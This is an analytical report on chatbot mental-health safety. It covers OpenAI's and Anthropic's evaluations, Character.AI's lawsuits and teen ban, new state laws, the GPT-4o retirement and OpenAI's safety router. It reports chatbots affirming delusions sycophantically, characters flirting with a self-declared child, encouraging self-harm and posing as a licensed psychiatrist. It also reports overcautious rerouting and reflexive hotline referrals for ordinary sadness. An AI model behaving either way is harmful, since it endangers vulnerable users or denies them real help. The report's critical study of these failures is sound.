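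Clinicians next helped with risks that build up slowly. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported that the company was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much history to include and how long it should remain relevant.

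The summaries begin to fill the gap in OpenAI's early guidance on users who return night after night. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

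The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a healthy person as suicidal, or to miss what a suicidal person had disclosed. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They cover self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help a user whose delusions grew from one conversation to the next but who never mentioned violence or suicide.

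OpenAI then widened its testing beyond emergencies. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published on 23 September, presents an open set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. AI companies had been relying on HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier collection of 5,000 health conversations, as a core test of how their models handle health questions, but it had far too few conversations about suicidal crises or psychosis to show whether a model is safe for people experiencing either. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. More than a quarter concerned postpartum depression, while about 15 (4.5%) involved a suicidal crisis and about 3 (0.9%) involved psychosis.

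MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Just over half are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. The simulated users include teenagers, carers, clinicians and adults seeking help for themselves.

For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria for a good response and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. This handles disagreement better than a single verdict of desirable or undesirable, because two psychiatrists who disagree about a whole reply may still agree that the chatbot should ask how long the person has gone without sleep. But if the points are simply added up, a reply that endorses a delusion could offset the lost points with warmth and practical advice.

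OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the non-acute conversations. The company's researchers concluded that users' views complement professional judgement but cannot replace it. They found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and to judge urgency.

In October, Digital Trends, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 39% chance of containing at least one breach if breaches were independent. In practice, they probably cluster in a smaller number of conversations that go badly wrong.

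The 99% is hard to reconcile with the 90.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, also in simulated self-harm conversations. The tests may differ, or the 99% may be for another model. Digital Trends names neither the models nor the test, so the 99% is a weak basis for claiming that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem.

### Anthropic's safeguards and results

Anthropic relied less on outside clinicians. In a late 2025 post, the company said it trains Claude on people's preferences between responses and on material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It also puts guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's published system prompt. It had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts.

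A classifier separate from the model scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to a helpline or trained professional through ThroughLine's network, which covers more than 170 countries. The banner appears even if Claude's reply is poor. Unlike OpenAI's alerts, which go to parents and trusted contacts, the banner leaves it to the user to contact someone.

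Anthropic tested its models without the system prompt. The table gives the share of appropriate responses, and a dash means the post contains no figure.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older model) | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk of self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
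| Recovering a real conversation about mental health or self-harm | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Recovering a conversation that may have been sycophantic | – | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

Opus 4.1 responded well to nearly all single messages but failed in 44% of the longer scenarios. This is some of the clearest published evidence that a chatbot's safety has to be tested over whole conversations.

In the recovery tests, Anthropic gave each model a real conversation with an older Claude model and asked it to continue. The earlier replies make it harder for the model to change course. Opus 4.5 changed course far more often than its predecessor in conversations about mental health or self-harm.

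In the sycophancy test, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. Yet when another Claude model played the user from the beginning, Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic thinks the low correction rate reflects a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. The 10% is also difficult to interpret because Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction.

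The two companies' scores do not show which company's model is better, because each company wrote its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of six models on conversations about suicide in mpathic's outside comparison, described in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). OpenAI had clinicians rate its model's responses and estimated how many users were affected. Anthropic did neither in its post, but it did publish a result that made its best model look bad. Anthropic reported no test of emotional reliance, although it had said in June that it wanted to discourage dependency.

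In a later statement of its crisis procedures, Anthropic added that it has an internal process for handling concerns from users or third parties, and that it uses evidence-based methods to judge how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Allan Brooks needed such a process when he wrote to OpenAI's support team and received advice about changing settings. Whether Anthropic's process works better in practice is unknown.

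### Who sets the standard

Diario TI objects that OpenAI designed MentalHealthBench, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the scores, so the results are not an independent clinical validation. The October 2025 results are even more open to this criticism, because OpenAI had written the taxonomies, trained the model on them, recruited the clinicians and built the tests from the same definitions. A model can raise its score from 50% to 97% by learning OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, even if that definition is wrong.

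Part of this is unavoidable, because a developer needs some standard before it can train a model, and the profession had not agreed on one. But OpenAI could have given outsiders more control over the standard. For *K-Bench* (2026), another mental-health benchmark, a panel of ten that included clinicians, patients, researchers and two AI developers first decided what the test should measure. Clinicians then rated the conversations independently, and the researchers calibrated their automated grader against the clinicians' consensus.

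The choice of grader is easier to fix. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored 20 models with a panel of three language models from different companies, which reduces the risk that a grader favours its own maker's style. Because MentalHealthBench is open, anyone can rerun it with a similar panel. Outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI's 2025 results because the company did not publish the taxonomies behind them.

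OpenAI has also cooperated with some independent testing, giving Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, privileged access and anonymised information about real use. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. OpenAI was less receptive when Common Sense Media faulted ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. It replied that it welcomed rigorous evaluation but that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

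Independent graders would still judge only the text of ChatGPT's responses. A psychiatrist who gives poor advice may find out at the next appointment, but the clinicians who rated the responses never learned how users fared. OpenAI could have tested for emotional reliance by repeating its trial with MIT, randomly assigning volunteers to the August or October model and asking about their dependence and social lives a month later. A similar trial for psychosis would be hard to justify, because the company would have to give vulnerable people a model it already believed was worse.

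## Companion apps: lawsuits, regulators and restrictions on minors

OpenAI could treat emotional reliance as a fault to train out of ChatGPT because people use it for many other things. Companion app makers are less free to do this because their customers come for a continuing relationship with a character, and a model that kept steering them back to their friends would be a worse version of what they signed up for.

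Under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI made several changes between October 2024 and November 2025. It gave teenagers a more cautious model, added time reminders and reports to parents, and finally removed teenagers from open-ended chat.

### Characters written by users

Character.AI supplies the language model, and users write the characters. eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that users can give a character an avatar and a voice and make it public for others to talk to. The user's description of the character works roughly like a system prompt, so when a teenager talks to a stranger's character, that stranger has written part of the model's instructions.

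*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the app, reports that it has more than 10 million characters. If moderators spent five minutes on each one, reviewing them all would take over 830,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 400 people. Even then, a character with a harmless description could produce harmful replies 300 messages into a conversation.

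In some cases the company removed characters only after outsiders found them. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that journalists found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

Characters are much easier to remove when a name identifies them. Disney sent Character.AI a legal demand on 18 September 2025, after child-safety groups reported that characters based on its films had behaved sexually towards accounts posing as children. By 1 October, searches for major Disney characters returned nothing, according to Greenbot's *Disney yanks its characters from Character.AI after child safety scandal*. Searching by name would not find an original character who ignores a child's stated age.

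Character.AI argued that users create all the characters, as they do in fan fiction. That is a fair point about authorship, but the company trained the model that wrote the replies. It also promoted the characters, for example by sending users emails from new ones to draw them back to the app.

### *Garcia* and the first changes

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* reports her allegation that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one character. She said he had withdrawn from other people and stopped playing sports. If so, that withdrawal would distinguish emotional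 reliance from ordinary use.

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Two Texas families filed a second suit that December. They alleged, among other things, that a character had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

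The company announced a larger set of changes the same month:

- a separate, more conservative model for teenagers, especially on romance;
- a pop-up directing users to a crisis line when software detected language about suicide or self-harm;
- a notice after an hour on the app, which teenagers would have less power to adjust than adults;
- more prominent reminders that characters are not real;
- parental controls, promised for early 2025.

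The separate model was the most substantial change because it altered the replies themselves. But the company relied on users to report their own age, so a 13-year-old who entered an adult's birth date got the adult model. The hourly notice was weaker because teenagers could still dismiss it with a click, and the company said only that this would "eventually" change, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The reminders that characters are not real may not have addressed the main problem, since a person can know that a character is software and still be attached to it.

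The parental tools report a child's activity and time on the app. Axios reported that all the parents in the first two lawsuits said they had not known their children used Character.AI. Families have to set up the reports, so the reports would not have reached these parents. OpenAI's parental controls have the same weakness.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's case proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed the product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas its characters expressed.

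That distinction matters for regulation as well as for damages, because a rule about who may use an app, or for how long, is easier to defend as a rule about design than one that dictates what a character may say. But Conway did not decide that the app had caused Setzer's death, and the parties settled before any trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded the agreement with Garcia, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. Conway's ruling is therefore still a preliminary decision by one trial judge, on a question that OpenAI has since raised in its own defence.

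### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks.

On the day the ban took effect, the company launched a replacement called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to choose-your-own-adventure apps. A teenager picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and makes choices as the plot branches. The format leaves teenagers much less room to talk to a character about their own lives.

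The company's reasons included concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Most of its earlier changes had aimed at bad replies. It now admitted that a long series of replies might harm a teenager even if nothing was wrong with any of them.

Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the ban was a response to a specific safety concern. In a Mashable interview reposted by CCStartup, he pointed to unanswered questions about long-term effects and to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The company did credit regulators, parents and safety experts, so outsiders know who had pressed it to act, but they don't know what its own records showed about the teenagers who used the app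 most.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, was more generous, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility this way.

SiliconANGLE reported that about 10% of the app's 20 million users would lose access. State attorneys general later found a similar proportion among American accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they counted 21.6 million accounts created by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The true share was probably higher, because children can lie about their age.

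### How age assurance works and fails

Character.AI introduced an age-checking system with the ban to avoid relying on users' stated ages. Software first estimates a user's age from account data and behaviour, and anyone it classifies as under 18 moves immediately to the restricted version. Users who dispute the result can submit a selfie and, if that is inconclusive, an identity document. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that an outside company, Persona, handles these checks, and that Character.AI says it never sees the documents.

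Like OpenAI's age prediction, the system can miss a minor or mistakenly restrict an adult. Making it stricter catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Suppose 2 million of 20 million users are minors. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 2% | 400,000 | 360,000 |
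| Middle | 90% | 5% | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 100,000 | 1,800,000 |

At the strict setting, nearly half of the restricted users would be adults, because adults greatly outnumber minors on the app.

The selfie check can help adults who were wrongly flagged, but it can't catch minors the software missed, because only flagged users take it. It may also let some flagged minors back in. At the middle setting, if a tenth of the 1.8 million flagged minors looked old enough to pass, 180,000 more minors would have access.

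Age verification started gradually and only in the United States, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand told one another that nothing had changed. In January 2026 the company still described its ban as applying to under-18s "in the U.S.", according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), but eSafety's guide for Australian parents lists the same restriction without that limit.

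Evidence that minors evade the ban is mostly anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says it is easy to sign up with a false age and points to young people who share their characters and chats on TikTok. According to Ryan (2026), in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*, investigators for New York's attorney general recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Ryan does not date the tests, so they may predate the ban. Character.AI disputes the attorney general's account of its safety practices.

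### From voluntary changes to legal duties

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The order did not require them to make any changes, but Character.AI announced its ban seven weeks later and cited questions from regulators as a reason.

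Two American states went further and wrote rules for the product itself.

| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for detecting signs of either and referring the user to crisis services | A protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services, with details published online |
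| Telling users it is AI | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled |
| Extra duties for minors | None | For users known to be minors: disclosure that it is AI, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation |

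These laws required little that Character.AI had not already announced. Its December 2024 changes included a crisis pop-up, disclaimers and a notice after one hour, which is stricter than the laws' reminder every three hours. The laws mainly made such features harder to drop, because a company that removes a required feature risks a penalty or a lawsuit. California will also require annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting them.

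Neither law forbids open-ended chat with minors, so Character.AI could lift its ban and still comply with both if it kept the reminders and the other protections. The week the company announced the ban, senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors, which would have made the restriction compulsory.

California's extra duties also apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Colorado's privacy law addresses this by also covering companies that "willfully disregard" a user's age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a Georgetown study of Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, identified five practices that bear on whether a platform can tell a user's age. Two of them, asking for an age at sign-up and sending age-related data over the network, make it hard for a company to claim it didn't know.

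China's regulator tried to address dependence more directly. A draft it published in December 2025 would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor used an emotional companion, and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. It would also have barred providers from designing services to replace people's social lives. The final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and may differ from the draft. The ban on designing for social replacement concerns a product's purpose, whereas the American laws concern notices and crisis procedures. It would also be much harder to enforce than a reminder requirement, because inspectors would have to infer a designer's intentions.

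States also used older laws. In January 2026, the day after the Garcia settlement appeared in court records, Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing teenagers from open-ended chat. That was true of the two laws on companion apps, but it doesn't address a claim about what happened before the ban.

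An unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint, filed in October, cites 2025 conversations in which characters allegedly encouraged self-harm and disordered eating, and a March 2025 email in which a user reported a character's abuse to the company's help centre. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* cautions that the circumstances in which the chats were produced are unclear. If the email is authentic, the company was told directly of the problem three months after it announced its separate model for teenagers.

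In May 2026, Pennsylvania took action over a character that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a false licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). This kind of harm can also affect adults, whom a ban on minors does not protect.

### A voluntary ban in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational pressures and said in court that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Ryan traces the decline to the founders' return to Google, so the bankruptcy does not prove that a companion app needs teenage users to survive.

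Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the ban on open-ended chat "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They added that the ban applied only to minors the company had identified, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover Stories. They wanted any buyer to accept conditions including age checks that do not rely on a stated birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers.

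They stepped in again in November, formally objecting to the sale of users' chat histories. Athrappully (2026), in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, quotes their argument that no one can transfer the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. Under that argument, a new owner would have to keep the crisis protocols and reminders but not the ban, because the New York and California laws do not contain one.

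On 2 December Character.ai named a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for its app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* names the venture fund Octave as the firm's backer. Disney, which had demanded the removal of its characters a year earlier, agreed to pay $20 million to license the technology. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will receive no accounts or data from users under 18 and says the buyer is committed to keeping its safety standards.

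The first promise depends on the same age estimates as the ban. The states believe the company recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, and those users' conversations would go to the buyer with everyone else's. The second promise states an intention. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that on 3 December the attorneys general and a privacy expert appointed to examine the sale asked the judge to postpone the approval hearing by a week.

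### Whether a ban protects teenagers

The best argument for a ban is that it does not require a perfect model. Judging users' ages to exclude teenagers is difficult, but it is a much smaller task than making millions of user-written characters respond appropriately to them over thousands of messages. A ban also addresses emotional attachment, which a content filter cannot do if every message is affectionate and harmless.

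Whether the ban reduces harm depends on where teenagers go next. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose that 100 teenagers each face one unit of risk on the version of the app made for them. After the ban, 60 stop using companions, 20 claim to be adults and face two units each on the adult model, and 20 move to an app with weaker safeguards, where they face three each. The total is still 100 units (20 × 2 + 20 × 3), so the ban has moved the risk without reducing it. If only 10 teenagers claim to be adults and 10 switch apps, the total falls to 50. A drawback specific to this ban is that teenagers who lie about their age to keep chatting also lose the protections of the teenage model.

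Some teenagers will move to general assistants. Meta, which also offers AI characters, announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to them worldwide until it had built a new version with more parental oversight. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* notes that Meta's ordinary assistant would stay available to them, with age-appropriate protections. That may be an improvement, since an assistant is not presented as a boyfriend, but lonely teenagers can still confide in it.

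Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed Character.AI's ban but objected that it left the design unchanged. The features that foster dependence still work on adults, and they do not become safe when a user turns 18. Her criticism is right, but it is a reason to do more, not a reason to oppose the ban. The research on farewells already supported stopping characters from pleading with adults who try to leave, and Character.AI could have done this as well as restricting minors.

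Teenagers also lose something under age restrictions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that is critical of the app, accepts that talking to a companion that seems empathetic and nonjudgmental can feel good, though it doubts the evidence that companions relieve loneliness. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users described age restrictions as the loss of a way of coping. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace it. One left a platform after it asked for a face scan, for fear of being hacked or identified. These accounts don't show how common such reactions are, but they come from the users a ban is most likely to hurt.

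On balance the ban was justified, because Character.AI could not show that its characters were safe for children and had received warnings for at least a year that some were not. The 27 days' notice it gave teenage users is harder to defend. A shrinking daily limit is a sensible way to end a habit, but someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may need more time, and a person to talk to afterwards, whereas Character.AI offered them Stories, another form of entertainment.

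## Users' objections to restriction: GPT-4o's removal, rerouted chats and adult mode

Adults also protested when a company took away a chatbot they had grown attached to. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, began moving emotional conversations to more cautious models that autumn, and promised adults a less restricted ChatGPT that it has not yet released. The people who objected could report how much the conversations had mattered to them, which classifiers and clinicians could not.

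### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

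OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers days after admitting that the model had sometimes failed to recognise delusion and emotional dependency. It later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI ended the reprieve after six months. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that people could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

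How small the 0.1% is depends on whom OpenAI counted. If it counted all 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. Most users also had no subscription and so could not have picked GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, those 800,000 would be 2% of the people who had the choice.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice, compared with the 27 days that Character.AI gave teenagers. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the models would remain available through the API, its service for programmers. But Wu points out that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest remaining fixed version was from November 2024, so even users who could program could no longer talk to the later one. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had shaped in response to these users' complaints, on 11 March.

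### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work, including 6% that did both. One person mourned an AI friend called Hugh and wished they could have said goodbye. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

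Many people were also angry about how OpenAI had made the change. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about rights or fair process, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The first group had only 31 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. In 22,879 of them, users gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it.

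| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

The shares are approximate because a language model sorted the posts and a post could count towards two reasons. Relationships were the most common reason, but most posts did not cite them, so a developer who treated the whole protest as a symptom of emotional reliance would misread it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, shows the same mixture of reasons. One Japanese user cried all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself.

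The most common theme in Wu's data was distrust of OpenAI and dissatisfaction with its response. Some OpenAI staff added to these feelings. Wu records a November 2025 post in which a member of the technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon.

### Grief as evidence

The posts are good evidence that users felt real attachment and loss. Lai cautions that people who write for an audience may exaggerate, but similar reactions on two other services make it hard to dismiss the posts as performance. She describes earlier research in which users of the companion app Soulmate spoke of its closure as a departure or a death, and Replika users grieved when the company removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

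Users' grief over losing GPT-4o does not show whether their attachment to it was harmful. People grieve for partners who treated them badly as well as for good friends, and a short post rarely shows what harm an attachment did to the writer. A person who writes that GPT-4o rescued them from depression may have been recovering, or may have stopped seeing other people.

The posts also can't show how typical the protesters were. Those Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from 381. If 800,000 people were still using GPT-4o each day, the accounts in Wu's study would amount to less than 1% of them. The other users may have been indifferent, or they may have been upset but not used X.

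The protesters still have a strong argument about abrupt loss. OpenAI had offered a warm, familiar conversational partner for more than a year, then withdrew it overnight without asking who depended on it. The best reply is that this is a reason to end access gradually, not to keep the model forever. But a delay also gives attachments more time to deepen. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

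OpenAI could have tested this by staggering the retirement, randomly giving some volunteers two weeks' notice and others three months', and surveying both groups about their mood, friendships and work before and after. If the people with longer notice coped better, the speed of the change was harmful. If the people who lost GPT-4o first were soon seeing more of their friends than those who still had it, that would suggest the attachment had been limiting their social lives.

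### Whether the newer models had lost their empathy

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the protesters' claim that the newer models were less empathetic. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, then used a language model to score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
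|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two were. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that worked with OpenAI on its trial also found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises.

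Keeman and Keeman's experiment does not quite establish their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They instructed every model to be warm and supportive, which could hide a difference in the models' usual manner. The scores are also close to the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. And they tested the models through the API, without the memory or months of conversation that ChatGPT users had lost. Users may miss a model they have talked to for months even if its replacement is equally empathetic.

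The experiment is better evidence against a different idea, that a model must become less empathetic to get better at noticing danger. It also complicates the complaint about over-caution, because the newer models' lower advice-safety scores mean they were more willing to give advice that the scoring guide reserves for professionals. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

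### Rerouted conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. According to The Decoder, the company presented it as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT passing messages to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au) dates the first public report to 27 September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said the router judged each message separately, switched models only temporarily, and applied to "sensitive and emotional topics". That category is much broader than acute distress, so someone describing a break-up or a parent's funeral could trigger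 a switch.

Routing let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while sending the conversations it handled worst to other models. But many subscribers had wanted GPT-4o back for those same conversations.

Users could not turn the router off and often could not tell when it had rerouted a chat, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". On OpenAI's own forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they could not keep a chat on the model they were paying for.

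OpenAI has a good reason not to let users turn off rerouting. A person whose delusions GPT-4o is reinforcing is likely to do so, and would then lose the safeguard when they most needed it. That does not justify hiding the change of model. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users have to suspect a change before they think to ask. A short label on each rerouted reply would have explained the sudden change in tone and left the safeguard in place.

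The Decoder reports that some users compared the newer models' tone to that of a therapist trying too hard to stay distant. Neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or manage their day, said it blocked content and responded warily to neutral remarks.

A more serious complaint appears in another forum thread, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*. The writer credits conversations with ChatGPT with saving their life twice. Since about August or September, they say, ChatGPT has responded when they confide in it by giving them phone numbers for crisis lines they have already tried and found cold. If the account is accurate, these replies resemble the immediate hotline referral that OpenAI's Model Spec had ruled out. One person's account cannot show how often this happened, but it describes a failure that would be counted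 as a success if success were measured by the number of crisis referrals.

**False alarms.** Whether OpenAI should reroute a message that is probably just sad depends on the costs of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the writer is in crisis, *b* the benefit of the careful model to someone who is, and *c* the cost of the switch to someone who is not. Rerouting does more good than harm when:

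*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If rerouting a person in crisis does 100 times as much good as an unnecessary switch does harm, OpenAI should reroute any message with more than about a 1% chance of coming from someone in crisis. This policy would be right even if most rerouted messages were false alarms. If the ratio is only ten to one, the threshold rises to about 9%.

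A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the router is a bad policy. Users' accounts suggest that *c*, the harm from each false alarm, may be greater than a moment's annoyance. Someone who gets a stiff reply whenever they mention feeling low may stop mentioning it, and then no system will detect it if they get worse. OpenAI can reduce *c* without missing more crises by making the careful model better to talk to.

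To settle the argument, OpenAI would need to have clinicians read a random sample of rerouted messages and judge how many needed special care. It would also need to check whether people confide less after being rerouted, and whether they turn to someone else or to no one. OpenAI can't answer these questions with tests built from deliberately difficult conversations, like those it published in October 2025, because such tests contain few examples of ordinary sadness.

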